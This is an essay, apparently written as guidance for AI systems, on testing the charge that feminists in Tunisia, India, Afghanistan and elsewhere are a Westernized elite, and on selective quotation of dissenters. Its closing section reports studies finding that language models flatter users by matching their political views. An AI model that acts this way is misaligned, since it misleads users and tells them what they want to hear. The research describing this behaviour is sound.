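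## Testing the charge that activists are a Westernized elite

Opponents of a women's rights movement often attack its advocates instead of answering their arguments. If a secular lawyer in Tunis calls the inheritance law unjust, they may call her Westernized, meaning that she got her ideas from France, lives in a comfortable suburb, draws her salary from a European foundation and has never spent a day with a woman like Souad Gharsalli. Users put this charge to AI systems too, usually as a question such as "Aren't these feminists just a Westernized elite?" The charge combines four claims, and evidence for one does little to support the others.

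Whether the ideas came from abroad is a question for historians. A foreign origin would disprove the claim that they are native to Tunisia, but it would not show whether they are right or how many Tunisians now hold them. Islam, for example, came to Tunisia from Arabia. The British consul had urged Ahmed Bey to abolish slavery there before he did so in 1846, and hardly anyone thinks this counts against abolition.

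An AI needs data on the members and leaders of women's movements to find out whether activists are richer and more urban than other women. If they are, their claim to speak for women is weaker, because they may have different things to gain or lose. For example, a lawyer with a salary can quarrel with her brothers over land without risking her livelihood, but a woman who depends on her brothers can't. But the lawyer's income doesn't weaken her reasons for thinking the land law unjust.

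Foreign funding appears in an organisation's accounts. A foreign donor who pays most of the bills can stop the work, while the women it is meant to help cannot, a mismatch that worried Laura Montanaro. Donors may also influence which problems the staff work on. But foreign funding doesn't prove that the staff would think differently without it. It helps to know whether they took the same position before the first grant.

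The claim that activists don't know the lives they describe is the most serious, because it can damage the argument itself. Suppose the lawyer says that sisters give up land only because their brothers bully them, when many do it in return for support she has overlooked. Then one of her premises is false. But her critic has to identify that mistake, not just point out that she lives in Tunis.

### Narayan on where her feminism began

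The philosopher Uma Narayan grew up in India and teaches in the United States, so she is an obvious target for the charge of being Westernized. In *Contesting cultures*, Narayan (1997) replies that she learned at home about the oppression of women, by watching how her mother lived. Oberlin College's *Issues of Multicultural and Global Feminism* quotes her as asking how she could respect her culture without reservation when there was "little justice or happiness for my mother in our house". Her elders also gave her contradictory instructions, wanting her to get an education and be able to earn a living but also to be a submissive wife. It isn't surprising that some girls given both instructions followed the first and questioned the second.

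This is good evidence that a woman can become a feminist without importing the idea, but it is one woman's account, and other daughters in similar households drew different conclusions. Narayan also arguably concedes too much by accepting that it matters where her feminism began, since her mother would have been just as unhappy if Narayan had first encountered feminism in an American seminar.

Narayan's next reply is that people condemn Westernization selectively. A politician who denounces feminism on television as a Western import seldom objects to television on the same grounds. Every society adopts some foreign things and rejects others, so being Western can't be the real reason for rejecting feminism. The politician must think feminism does some harm that television doesn't, and he should say what it is. Narayan finds a similar argument in the United States, where opponents call feminist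 ideas "unAmerican" because they conflict with supposedly national Christian values.

Narayan also questions what counts as the tradition that feminists are accused of betraying. Colonisers described India and the West as opposites to prove Western superiority, and nationalists did so to defend what was being taken from India. Some of the customs they labelled national traditions were recent or belonged to a small part of the population, and even an ancient custom may be a bad one.

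Narayan (2004), in *Undoing the 'package picture' of cultures*, also warns that many feminists, in trying to respect cultural differences, repeat the colonial notion that "Western" and "non-Western" cultures are separate packages, each with its own kind of woman. An AI makes this mistake when it begins an answer about India by contrasting "traditional Indian values" with "Western feminism", because the contrast treats every Indian feminist as Western.

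### Feminists in the anticolonial movements

The historian Kumari Jayawardena's study of women's movements in Asia and the Middle East, first published in 1986, provides broader evidence than a single autobiography can. In an excerpt from it, *Feminism and Nationalism in the Third World* (2018), she argues that struggles for women's emancipation were an essential part of the resistance to colonial rule. The women who demanded schooling and the vote in the early 20th century often belonged to the same movements that sought to end European rule.

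Jayawardena also shows that colonial rule could restrict women's freedom in ways that were later mistaken for tradition. In the Kandyan regions of Sri Lanka, custom allowed couples to divorce by mutual consent and women to have more than one husband. Missionaries and foreign rulers condemned these customs as barbaric, as did male reformers from the local middle class, who wanted what Jayawardena calls "civilized housewives". Someone who now defends strict monogamy there as ancestral custom may be defending a norm that came from Victorian Britain.

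Tunisian arguments for women's rights have a local history. *Behind Bolted Doors*, an essay on early Arab debates about women, contrasts the Egyptian lawyer Qasim Amin, who pointed to progress in Europe and to women judges in Wyoming, with the Tunisians Abdelaziz Thâalbi and Tahar Haddad, who argued that scripture had never commanded veiling or seclusion. Haddad had studied at the Zaytuna, the mosque school of Tunis, and helped organise the country's first independent trade unions. In a 1930 book he argued that the inheritance rules could also change as society did, so a user who says that foreign donors brought the idea of equal inheritance to Tunisia is wrong by several decades. The book doesn't show that Tunisians agreed with Haddad, however, and the Zaytuna's scholars condemned him for it.

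Even a reform that resembles a European one may have local causes. MERIP's *Women and Gender in the Middle East* (1994) describes the historian Beth Baron's research on the spread of marriage for companionship among better-off Egyptians. Baron pointed to economic changes in Egypt rather than direct copying of Western habits. These changes included a crisis in 1907 that put the usual payments for a bride beyond most families' means.

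Jayawardena's history shows that feminism was homegrown in much of Asia, but it does much less to rebut the claim about class, because it also shows that the early leaders were largely an elite. She says that the local bourgeoisie dominated most of these movements and sought only limited reforms in law, education and the professions, which had little effect on the daily lives of most women. The main exceptions were countries such as China and Vietnam, where peasants and workers pushed the struggle further.

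### Why the suspicion has a history

People have some reason to distrust Western talk of women's rights. Lord Cromer, who governed Egypt for Britain from 1883 to 1907, held that the veil kept Egyptians backward and that they would have to give it up. In England, he helped found and later presided over the Men's League for Opposing Women's Suffrage. The historian Leila Ahmed discusses both facts together in *Women and Gender in Islam* (1992). According to her account, reproduced in *Colonialism and Gender* (2013), Cromer dismissed Egyptian women's preference for women doctors by saying that in the civilized world "attendance by medical men is still the rule". His government cut back the medical training that had been available to Egyptian women before the British came.

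Ahmed concludes that colonial officials used the language of feminism to attack other men's religions while fighting feminism at home. She thinks Amin's 1899 book caused such an uproar because it repeated the colonial story that Islam was inferior and the veil proved it. She also thinks Amin mostly wanted to replace Islamic-style male dominance with the Western style. Ruhl quotes her in *Contesting Imperial Feminisms* as saying that this history gave feminism outside the West "the taint of having served as an instrument of colonial domination".

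The taint also made it harder to discuss the veil on its merits. In 1929 Habib Bourguiba, then a young nationalist, defended the veil as part of a Tunisian identity that France threatened, so his defence was as much about the French as about what women should wear. He later campaigned against the veil as president of an independent Tunisia.

Ahmed explains why a Tunisian may associate "women's rights" with an occupying army, and an AI that dismisses this reaction as ignorance gets the history wrong. But Cromer's hypocrisy doesn't show that seclusion was good for Egyptian women, and Ahmed doesn't argue that it was. She wants women in the Middle East to drop the colonial terms of the debate and look critically at their own heritage, where she finds an egalitarian strand that early Muslim rulers and jurists suppressed.

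### Professors and the women they write about

The case against activists as observers of other women's lives comes largely from feminists. Mohanty (1988), in *Under Western Eyes*, examined a series of books about women in the Third World and found that many of them portrayed an "average third-world woman" who was poor, ignorant, bound by tradition and a victim. One book began by stating that all African women are politically and economically dependent. Mohanty asked whether anyone in the 1980s could imagine a book called "Women of Europe: Roots of Oppression". She objected that an author who decides beforehand that women are powerless can only collect examples of powerless women, and will not find out where women have power and where they lack it.

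Mohanty extends this criticism to middle-class, urban African and Asian scholars who write about rural or working-class women and take their own lives as the norm. Her argument is more useful to opponents of local activists than Ahmed's because it applies to women from the society they describe. But she is criticizing a method, so her argument doesn't condemn everyone from the city. Her example of good work is a study of the lacemakers of Narsapur in southern India by Maria Mies, a German sociologist. Mies found out how the women worked, who sold the lace and why everyone, including the women, called them housewives although they were producing for export. Research like this gives a foreigner a better understanding of the lacemakers than a lawyer in Delhi has without it.

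In *"Under Western Eyes" Revisited*, Mohanty (2002) says that she wrote the original essay in the hope of solidarity across borders. She says she never believed that feminists can't generalise across cultures, though readers have often taken her to mean this. She also approves of a reading by the sociologist Sylvia Walby, who points out that Mohanty was calling much of white Western feminism wrong, not just different. Mohanty needed a standard that both sides could share to make that judgment.

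Activists may also belong to an elite in one respect and not in another. Kafila's *Doing Feminism from the Global South* (2026) observes that a woman professor in India has power over her driver and her domestic servant, and more if she comes from a dominant caste. But she is relatively powerless when a man of any class is in a position to attack her sexually. Her position therefore gives a user much more reason to doubt what she says about servants' wages than what she says about rape.

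Saba Mahmood's *Politics of Piety* (2005) raises a harder problem. Mahmood, an anthropologist, spent two years in the 1990s with women from poor and comfortable districts of Cairo who met in mosques to teach one another scripture and become more devout. They practised modesty as a discipline, and some wore the veil partly to become modest, much as a pianist does years of exercises to learn to play. Feminists tended to explain such women either as victims who had absorbed their own subordination or as secret rebels. Mahmood thought both explanations depended on the assumption, which the women denied, that everyone at bottom wants to be free of religious authority.

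If Mahmood is right, an activist can know every fact about a devout woman's circumstances and still misunderstand what she is trying to do. The sociologist Deniz Kandiyoti, whose work MERIP also reviews, explains the same conservatism in more practical terms. She suggests that many women are trying to restore a bargain in which they accepted men's authority in return for benefits such as financial support or power over the household in later life. Either explanation could be true of a Tunisian woman who opposes equal inheritance, and neither would be a case of "false consciousness."

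In *Decolonizing Universalism* (2019), Serene Khader replies by defining feminism as opposition to sexist oppression. She argues that a person can oppose this everywhere without holding that every woman should become independent of her family or question her religion. On this view, the women in Cairo are not a counterexample, because a feminist has no reason to object to their piety as such. She can still object if their husbands are allowed to beat them or leave them destitute. Khader also thinks the right way to reduce oppression varies from place to place, and that a reform which works in Sweden may leave poor women elsewhere worse off if it takes away the support they rely on.

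Khader's version of universalism withstands most of Mahmood's arguments, but people still have to decide whether a particular rule oppresses women or is part of a way of life they value. They disagree, for example, about a rule that gives women a half share of the family land. Mahmood would be more reluctant than Khader to assume that an outsider can tell. On either view, an AI should report what devout women say they are aiming at before it reports anyone's theory of why they say it.

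### What donors change

Islah Jad, a Palestinian scholar of women's organisations, makes the argument about money from within the movement. According to The Communication Initiative's summary of one of her papers, a mass movement that had drawn in women from grassroots groups across Palestine gave way, over about 15 years, to "NGO-ization", a process begun by members of left-wing parties. During the first Palestinian uprising, which began in 1987, the organisers of the women's committees needed to be known and trusted by their neighbours, and they spent their days visiting and persuading people. The director of a non-governmental organisation (NGO) needs other skills, such as good English and the ability to write the reports donors require. She works with a "target group" for the length of a project and may have no reason to see those women again after the grant ends.

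*NGOs*, a summary of Jad's 2007 article, reports that many people came to see these organisations as donor-driven and as pursuing an elitist Western agenda. Secular grassroots work declined, and Islamist groups took its place. NGOs probably weren't the only cause, since Islamist groups also ran clinics and schools and benefited from anger at the Palestinian leadership. Still, Jad's account of how donors change an organisation is convincing, because the organisation only has to hire different people and answer to different people, which requires no conspiracy and no one to change her mind about women's rights.

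Jad doesn't conclude that these NGOs' claims are false. They can run services, gather information and argue women's case abroad. An AI can therefore cite a donor-funded organisation's figures on domestic violence, after checking how they were collected, without calling the organisation "the Palestinian women's movement".

In *Reclaiming Third World Feminism* (2014), the philosopher Ranjoo Seodu Herr takes these criticisms seriously but, unlike nationalists, concludes that feminists should respect what local women are already doing. These women often don't demand equality outright. They work with men to improve their families' living standards or win self-government, and take up inequality between the sexes later. Some indigenous women put their nation's self-determination first, and Herr objects to feminists who explain this as false consciousness or adaptive preference.

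Herr thinks it would be dangerous for feminists to leave national politics to the men who call them inauthentic, because those men would then decide alone what the nation's values are. She quotes Narayan's claim that feminists' criticisms are "no less 'representative'" of their society's changing realities than their accusers' views. This is true if "representative" means that the criticisms come out of life in that society, but it doesn't mean that most people share them. Respecting local women, as Herr does, also doesn't settle what to do when they disagree. Tunisian women on both sides of the inheritance question are local, and the 40% who supported equal shares in the 2017 poll are far too many to be a Westernized elite.

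### The Jordanian experiment

If foreign backing discredits a cause, telling people about that backing should reduce their support for the cause. The political scientists Sarah Bush and Amaney Jamal tested this in Jordan, where most people distrusted the United States, which had pressed for more women in politics. They published the results in *Anti-Americanism, Authoritarianism, and Attitudes about Women in Politics* (2015) and summarised them for the political science site Good Authority.

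In November 2010 interviewers questioned a national sample of 1,650 adults in Jordan, randomly divided into three groups. All three groups heard that Jordan reserved seats in parliament for women. One group also heard that an organisation funded by the American government supported women's participation in politics, and another heard that some Jordanian imams supported it. The interviewers then asked about women in politics, including whether respondents would vote for a woman running for parliament.

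| What respondents heard | Share willing to vote for a woman |
|---|---|
| The quota only | 64% |
| The quota and American support | 66% |
| The quota and support from imams | 64% |

The American endorsement did not measurably reduce support, and the imams' endorsement did not measurably raise it, although most respondents trusted their local imams. If the groups were about equal in size, the 95% margin of error on a difference between two of them is nearly 6 percentage points. The American endorsement could therefore have lowered support by about 4 points or raised it by about 8, but a large average backlash is unlikely. In the Egyptian experiment, by contrast with the imams' endorsement, a Qur'anic argument did raise support for women leaders. Perhaps the verse worked because it gave people a reason, which an endorsement does not. This is a guess, because the studies took place in different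 countries and asked different questions.

Both endorsements, however, reduced support more among women who opposed the monarchy than among women who supported it, although the two groups had similar views about gender. Bush and Jamal had not expected this and call the evidence preliminary. They suggest that in an autocracy, people's attitude to the government affects how they respond to endorsements. A woman who dislikes the king may see the quota, his American allies and the approving imams as parts of one arrangement. If this holds up, a movement with foreign support could lose the women who are readiest to criticise the state.

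The experiment tested the effect of one sentence about one quota. Bush and Jamal infer from this that American efforts to promote women's representation are more likely to help than to hurt, which seems a large conclusion to draw from so little. A Jordanian activist's opponents spend years calling her a foreign agent, and respondents heard nothing like that. But the result does give an AI reason to doubt anyone who states as established fact that Western support discredits Arab feminists with their own public.

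### Foreign money on both sides

Opponents of women's rights movements also have foreign allies. When a reproductive health bill came before Kenya's Senate in 2020, critics said it would open the way to abortion on demand. Odanga Madung and Brian Obilo, researchers who worked with the Mozilla Foundation, traced coordinated Twitter campaigns against the bill to CitizenGO, a conservative petition group based in Madrid that campaigns for "life, family and liberty". Their report, *Exporting Disinformation* (2022), describes hashtags that looked like spontaneous Kenyan anger but were part of an organised effort.

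CitizenGO's position in Kenya is closely parallel to that of donor-funded feminists. It has Kenyan staff, and Ann Kioko, who led its African campaigns, is Kenyan. Calling her a puppet of Madrid would be as unfair as calling a Tunisian lawyer a puppet of Brussels. Kenyan opposition to abortion also predates CitizenGO, which was founded in 2013. Kenyan churches fought the abortion clause of the new constitution in 2010, with some American help. The hashtags are poor evidence of how many Kenyans opposed the bill, but judging whether the bill was good still requires reading it.

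An AI that mentions one side's foreign donors should also look for the other side's. If it finds both, it should report both, with the amounts where they are public. If it finds foreign money on only one side, that may be because journalists or the government have looked only there.

Governments can use the charge against activists, as Tunisia shows. A 2011 decree, meant to free associations from state control after the revolution, also requires them to declare foreign funding within a month. An association that fails to do so gets a warning, then a suspension, and finally faces dissolution, according to JINHA's *Women's Associations in Tunisia*. In October 2025 the authorities used the decree to suspend the Tunisian Association of Democratic Women for a month. The association, founded in 1989, runs shelters and helped bring about the country's law on violence against women. Its head, Raja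 Dahmani, told reporters that it "fully complies with legal procedures", according to Arab News' *Tunisia suspends ATFD women's rights group* (2025).

The authorities said they acted because they needed financial audits and missing documents. They gave a more specific reason to a second group, which defends migrants and social rights. Reuters' *Tunisia imposes one-month suspension on migrant-rights group* (2025) quotes an official of that group as saying that the government wanted to audit the group's foreign funding. Almashriqia's *Concern Over the Dissolution of Civil Society Bodies* reports the view that such audits are necessary for transparency at a sensitive time. Many democracies also require associations to disclose money from abroad. But an audit doesn't require an association to close its shelters, so a suspension needs some further justification.

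The wider pattern makes it hard to believe that the audit was routine. Amnesty International counted at least 14 organisations that received 30-day suspensions within four months. FIDH's *Tunisia* (2025) calls the use of the decree political. In April 2026 a court suspended the Tunisian human rights league, which had shared the Nobel Peace Prize in 2015. *Tunisia Suspends Rights Groups That Shaped Its Democracy* reports that the league had been told of faults in its funding declarations and said it had corrected them. Amnesty International's *Tunisia* (2026) reports that by May 2026 dozens of organisations were at risk of dissolution, and President Saied had called groups that work on migration "traitors" and foreign agents.

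When a government punishes associations, it affects the evidence an AI can find. Local people may be afraid to join or give money, so an association comes to depend even more on foreigners, and its opponents can cite that dependence as proof that it has no support at home. A suspended association also can't easily publish its accounts or answer an accusation, while the accusation stays online, where models learn from it.

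### What to look up before answering

When a user asks whether Tunisian feminists are a Westernized elite, the AI should first identify which organisation the user means, because the answer for an association of lawyers in Tunis may be wrong for a union of women farm workers. It should check who the members are, as it would for any group that claims to speak for women. It should also find out who funds the organisation, when that funding began, and whether people in the country argued for the same thing before then. If it can't find the membership figures or the accounts, it should say so rather than assume the organisation is like most NGOs.

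National surveys can help test the claim about class by showing whether support for a demand is confined to educated women in the cities. In Morocco, for example, researchers can compare the answers of urban and rural women. An organisation with wealthy leaders may still hold a view that many poor women share.

To support the claim that activists don't know other women's lives, a critic needs to identify something specific the activists have got wrong. If a user says that activists in Tunis don't understand the countryside, the AI can ask what the activists have got wrong, or try to find out.

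The AI should then answer each part of the charge separately. It might say that an association's leaders are mostly professionals, that it takes European money, that Tunisians were already debating its central demand in 1930, and that most Tunisian women polled in 2017 opposed that demand. All of that could be true, and the inheritance law could still be unjust, because a view's origin doesn't show that it is false. The same applies to conservative views. An argument against abortion may be sound even if a Kenyan first read it in a petition from Madrid.

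## Avoiding the selective use of dissenters

An AI can quote a woman accurately and still mislead the user about what she thinks. In October 2001 the Revolutionary Association of the Women of Afghanistan (RAWA), a feminist organisation that had worked for a secular democracy since 1977, opposed both the Taliban and the American bombing campaign against them. Quoting only its views on the Taliban could make it sound like a supporter of the war, while quoting only its views on the bombing could make it sound indifferent to the Taliban.

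Selective amplification means quoting the internal critics who confirm what the speaker or audience already thinks, while leaving out other critics or the rest of what the quoted critics said. Checking an organisation's membership and funding won't reveal this, because the fault lies with whoever is quoting.

### Narayan's emissary, mirror and authentic insider

Western audiences often assign a role to a speaker from India or Egypt before they hear her. Uma Narayan, who rejects the charge that feminists like her are Westernized, describes three of these roles in a chapter of her 1997 book *Dislocating Cultures*.

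The emissary presents the riches of her culture, such as its philosophy, art and sacred texts. An audience that knows nothing about India except its poverty may badly need this. But this heritage often belongs to an educated minority, and a woman who has come to celebrate a culture can hardly bring up the treatment of widows.

Some discussions of India serve mainly to show Westerners their own faults, above all colonialism and racism. Those faults are real, but the discussion is still about the West. It includes Indian women only as people Europeans wronged, and leaves out what Indian men and governments do to them.

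The authentic insider reports on how her culture treats women, and her audience believes her because she belongs to that culture. The role invites her to criticise her own society, which makes it attractive to feminists. But the audience assumes she speaks for hundreds of millions of women, and may regard an Indian woman who disagrees with her as less authentic. Westerners may also decide that only insiders can discuss the subject, which excuses them from learning enough to judge whether she is right.

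An AI can assign roles to its sources in the same way. If a user asks how India treats its women, it may answer by citing goddesses and ancient women philosophers, the damage British rule did, or one memoir by a woman who fled an arranged marriage. Narayan has written about both colonial distortions and violence against Indian wives, so an answer that used her in only one role would misrepresent her.

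### Afghanistan in 2001

On 17 November 2001, six weeks after the bombing of Afghanistan began, Laura Bush, the US first lady, gave a radio address about Afghan women. She said that because of recent military gains they were "no longer imprisoned in their homes", and that the fight against terrorism was also a fight for their rights and dignity.

RAWA had done much to document the Taliban's oppression of women, but it didn't think war was the remedy. Three days after the attacks of 11 September, RAWA (2001) asked Americans to distinguish the people of Afghanistan from "a handful of fundamentalist terrorists". That October, Dawn's *Rawa calls for uprising to get rid of Taliban* reported that a spokeswoman had accused the United States of aggression and called for a mass uprising in which Afghanistan's former king would play a part.

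RAWA also objected to America's allies on the ground, the militias of the Northern Alliance. In the Institute for Public Accuracy's *Afghan Women Warn Against the Northern Alliance*, RAWA spokeswoman Tahmeena Faryal said that forces by then in the alliance had used rape, abduction and forced marriage as weapons between 1992 and 1996. On the same page, Fahima Vorgetts, who had run a women's literacy programme in Kabul, said that she and others had once had to beg people to arrange an event about Afghan women. "Now people are listening to what we say about the Taliban," she said, but they also needed to listen to what the women said about the Northern Alliance.

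In the best-known criticism of this episode, *Do Muslim Women Really Need Saving?* (2002), the anthropologist Lila Abu-Lughod observes that RAWA appeared on Oprah Winfrey's television show and won an award from *Glamour* magazine, yet only its messages about the Taliban reached the public. She based this claim on her impression of the coverage, without counting articles or broadcasts, though Vorgetts's experience supports it.

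Abu-Lughod argues that talk of "saving" women implies that the rescuer knows what they should become. She compares Laura Bush's address with *Our Moslem Sisters*, a book that women missionaries produced from a 1906 conference in Cairo. The missionaries offered to make Muslim women's voices heard because, they wrote, "They will never cry for themselves". She also thinks the address did not separate the causes of Afghan women's suffering. The Taliban had shut women out of work and school, but malnutrition and ill health were much older problems that removing the Taliban would not solve.

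Abu-Lughod uses the burqa, the robe that covers a woman's face and body, as her main example of how an observer can read too much into one act. The Guardian portrayed Suheila Siddiqi, a surgeon and a general, as the woman who stood up to the Taliban because she refused to wear it. A reader who took Siddiqi for an opponent of covering would have been wrong, because the article later mentioned that she wore a gauzy veil over her hair. Abu-Lughod expected that most Afghan women, once free to choose, would pick some other modest covering, though she says she is no expert on Afghanistan.

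Abu-Lughod wants outsiders to form alliances with people who are already trying to improve women's lives, and she credits an American feminist campaign with helping to stop an oil company's pipeline deal with the Taliban. Her support for outside involvement matters in 2026 because Amnesty International USA reports that the Taliban forbid women's voices in public and urges the American government to lead efforts to protect Afghan women. An AI would be misusing Abu-Lughod's work if it answered an Afghan woman's request for foreign pressure with a lecture on colonial rescue fantasies.

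RAWA didn't represent Afghan women as a whole either. At the Bonn conference on Afghanistan's future in late 2001, it rejected any compromise with Islamic government. According to a report that Abu-Lughod cites, most of the women activists there thought reform had to start from Islam. Fatima Gailani, an adviser to one of the delegations, said that if she asked Afghan women to vote for secularism, they would "tell me to go to hell". In a late 2005 ABC News poll, 87% of Afghans said the overthrow of the Taliban had been good for their country. Respondents could welcome the overthrow and still condemn the bombing, and American troops were in the country during the interviews. Even so, the figure makes it hard to claim that RAWA spoke for most Afghans about the war.

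If a user asks whether Afghan women wanted the invasion, the AI should report that RAWA opposed both the invasion and the Taliban, that other women activists disagreed with RAWA about Islam, and that most Afghans later approved of the Taliban's removal. RAWA did not change its mind. As the Taliban returned in August 2021, it said in an interview, *RAWA responds to the Taliban takeover* (Kolhatkar, 2021), that it was a "joke" to count women's rights among the aims of the United States and NATO.

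### Dabashi's accusation and the reply to it

RAWA publicly rejected Western governments' use of its evidence. Some critics blame writers who don't reject such use of their work. Azar Nafisi taught English literature in Tehran until she resigned over the Islamic Republic's restrictions, and then held a private class for seven of her women students. Her memoir *Reading Lolita in Tehran* (2003) became a bestseller in the United States. Hamid Dabashi, a professor of Iranian studies at Columbia University, called her a "native informer and colonial agent" in his 2006 essay *Native Informers and the Making of the American Empire*, and argued that her book helped prepare Americans for a war on Iran. He also called her a "comprador intellectual", which Slate explains as a comparison with the Chinese employees of British trading firms.

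Dabashi doesn't deny what Nafisi reports. He says that Iran has murdered secular intellectuals and created "a state of gender apartheid". He objects that she packages an element of truth for a belligerent power. One of his examples is the book's cover, which shows two young women in headscarves reading something. He says that the publisher cropped a news photograph from Iran's 2000 parliamentary election, and that the women were reading a reformist newspaper. If so, the cover hides their interest in their country's politics and makes them look like girls reading a forbidden novel.

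In a Boston Globe column republished by the Middle East Forum as *Book Clubbed*, Dabashi says Nafisi's memoir omits the Shah's atrocities and the American role in the 1953 coup that restored him to power. Amaney Jamal, one of the political scientists behind the Egyptian and Jordanian experiments, says in the same column that it omits Islamic strands of feminism in Iran. A reader can check such omissions, and an AI that relied on the memoir alone would repeat them. But a memoir doesn't have to cover all of Iranian politics. Dabashi's larger claims are much weaker. He infers Nafisi's purpose partly from her associates in Washington, and offers no evidence that her readers became more willing to support a war. Nafisi replied briefly that she was not a neoconservative and cared more about literature than politics.

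The political scientist Rochelle Terman has the best reply to this kind of accusation. Her paper *Ayaan Hirsi Ali and the Double-Bind of Muslim Women's Rights* describes the position of Muslim women who object to violence in their own communities. Anti-Muslim campaigners cite their complaints as proof that Muslims are uniquely misogynist. If the women object to that, other people accuse them of making excuses for fundamentalists. Many are tempted to say nothing, and Terman, who comes from a Muslim background, says she feels this temptation every day.

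Terman objects to some critics of empire judging a feminist on her "recruitability", meaning how easily someone else could exploit what she says. Almost any true report of a beating fails that test, since a bigot can quote it. In a later article, *Islamophobia, Feminism and the Politics of Critique* (2016), she adds that such criticism belittles activists who work in Muslim countries and projects an American and European experience onto them.

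Terman doesn't defend everyone whom Dabashi's argument might condemn. She supported Brandeis University's decision to withdraw an honorary degree from Ayaan Hirsi Ali, a Somali-born critic of Islam, because Hirsi Ali had said that "we are at war with Islam" and wanted all Muslim schools closed. Hirsi Ali can be held responsible for these statements because she made them herself. An AI should likewise hold a critic responsible for what she said, and report other people's use of it as a separate fact about them.

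### Triple talaq in India

Shah Bano was the divorced wife whose case Susan Moller Okin described and whose court victory the Indian government undid. Hindu nationalists welcomed the 1985 judgment as an argument for replacing Muslim family law with a single civil code. In November of that year, after Muslim leaders had visited her, Shah Bano put her thumbprint on an open letter rejecting the judgment. She may have meant it or given way to pressure, but from then on both sides could quote her.

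Her husband had divorced her by triple talaq, in which a man ends his marriage at once by saying "talaq" ("I divorce you") three times. Later judgments restricted the practice but didn't end it. According to *AIDWA's signature campaign on Muslim women issues*, a left-wing organisation submitted a petition from more than 25,000 Muslim women in 2008 that covered triple talaq among other subjects. By then Muslim women had also started the Bharatiya Muslim Mahila Andolan (BMMA), the Indian Muslim Women's Movement. Its co-founder Niaz says in *Diverse Voices of Feminism* (2020) that its founders wanted to bring neglected voices into the women's movement.

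BMMA interviewed 4,710 Muslim women in ten states between July and December 2013. The Logical Indian's *92% of Indian Muslim Women Want a Total Ban on Oral Talaq* reports the result as the view of the country's Muslim women. The Wire's *Muslim Women Want Reforms in Personal Laws, Study Reveals* adds that the women wanted a written family law based on Qur'anic justice. Among the poorer women, 95.5% had never heard of the All India Muslim Personal Law Board, a private body made up mostly of male scholars that claims to speak for Indian Muslims on family law.

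BMMA used its own network of activists rather than a simple random sample, which would have given the 92% a margin of error of less than one percentage point. Of the women surveyed, 525, or 11%, were divorced, compared with under 1% of Muslim women who had ever married in the 2011 census, though the census may have missed informal divorces. The excess of divorced women can't explain the result by itself, because even if all 525 wanted a ban, 91% of the others must have wanted one too. It is harder to allow for any influence from the interviewers, who belonged to an organisation campaigning for the ban. The survey is good evidence that many poor Muslim women hated triple talaq, but 92% is not a reliable estimate of the national figure.

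The Personal Law Board responded by collecting signatures. Its ally Asma Zehra first aimed for a million, to refute what The Siasat Daily's *Signature campaign in favour of Muslim Personal Law* calls the "false propaganda" that Muslim women wanted a ban. Later, as chief organiser of the Board's women's wing, she told about 20,000 women in Jaipur that 35 million women had signed forms in favour of sharia and triple talaq, according to DT Next's *3.50 crore women support Shariyat, triple talaq*. That would be well over half of adult Muslim women, since the 2011 census counted about 84 million Muslim girls and women of all ages.

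The two figures can both describe the same women's views of triple talaq only if a great many women told BMMA one thing and the Board another. That is possible, because the Board's forms combined support for sharia with support for triple talaq, and a devout woman would find it hard to refuse to sign for sharia. BMMA's respondents also wanted Qur'anic law, but they thought triple talaq violated it.

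In 2017 the Supreme Court heard several women's petitions against triple talaq. BMMA supported the petitions and the Board opposed them. SabrangIndia reports that the petitioners also challenged polygamy and the rule that a divorced woman must marry another man before she can return to her husband. The Court considered only triple talaq and struck it down that August by three votes to two.

The ruling Hindu nationalist Bharatiya Janata Party had already taken up the cause. In his Independence Day speech a week before the judgment, Prime Minister Narendra Modi praised the women fighting triple talaq, and two of the petitioners, Ishrat Jahan and Shayara Bano, later joined his party. In December 2017 the lower house passed a bill that would jail a husband for up to three years for using triple talaq, as LensCulture's *Folie a deux over triple talaq* notes. After a long delay in the upper house,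 the bill became law in 2019.

The Bebaak Collective, a Muslim feminist group that had argued against triple talaq in court, opposed the criminal penalty for it. The judgment had already made the words legally void, so a man who spoke them was still married. In prison he couldn't support his wife and children. The group and its allies also objected that a Hindu man who abandoned his wife faced no such sentence, and they feared that the police would use the law against Muslim men.

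| Organisation | Should triple talaq end a marriage? | Should a man go to prison for using it? |
|---|---|---|
| BMMA | No | Yes |
| Bebaak Collective | No | No |
| Personal Law Board and its women's wing | Yes | No |

An AI that describes the dispute as Muslim women against the clerics leaves out the women in the second and third rows. A government supporter might want this version because it makes the Act sound like what Muslim women asked for. An opponent of the government might present BMMA as the government's dupe, which would be just as misleading. NDTV reported that when the survey came out, activists were calling for a law to criminalise unilateral divorce, and one campaigner said in DW's *A tough fight to end 'triple talaq'* that judgments alone were not enough. BMMA had wanted the law, and the politicians who passed it had their own reasons for doing so.

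Hindu nationalists continue to embrace BMMA's findings. In November 2025 *Muslim women demand ban on polygamy & child marriage* (2025), in the Hindu nationalist weekly Organiser, publicised a new BMMA survey of 2,500 low-income Muslim women, 87% of whom wanted polygamy to be a crime. The article called the findings a crisis "unfolding within India's Muslim community". But India's National Family Health Survey of 2019–21 found 1.9% of married Muslim women and 1.3% of married Hindu women in polygamous marriages. India has five to six times as many Hindus as Muslims, so most of the wives in such marriages are probably Hindu. BMMA's respondents should be heard about their own lives, and an AI that repeats their answers when asked about polygamy in India should also give the Hindu figure.

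### Governments that present approving women

A government can also stage support from women to discredit those who oppose it. On 16 May 1958, during Algeria's war of independence, rebellious French generals held a demonstration in Algiers to show that the country wanted to stay French. The sociologist Marnia Lazreg, whom Abu-Lughod quotes, says the generals bused in a few thousand men from nearby villages and a few women, whom French women solemnly unveiled.

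The Taliban staged a similar event in September 2021. About 300 women in black robes, most with their faces covered, waved Taliban flags in a Kabul university hall and then marched outside under armed guard. They said the women protesting against the new government didn't represent Afghan women. Taliban fighters had beaten some of those protesters days before.

Some of the 300 may have meant what they said. Conservative women exist in every country, and assuming they never speak for themselves is another way of not listening to them. The march is poor evidence because women who disagreed could not have held one. The Jaipur gathering is better evidence in this respect, since women who opposed the Board could and did campaign in India, though some would have faced repercussions at home. An AI should report a woman's statement of approval and say whether others could safely have contradicted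 her.

### How an AI could commit either fault

AI systems tend to agree with the user. Perez and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations*, gave models short biographies of invented users and found that larger models were more likely to give the political answers such a user would favour. Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, found that AI assistants judged an argument more favourably when the user claimed to like it. Both studies tested models far weaker than those of 2026, and neither examined which critics a model quotes. Their findings suggest but do not show that a user who sounds hostile to Islam will hear more from Hirsi Ali and a user who sounds hostile to America will hear more from Dabashi.

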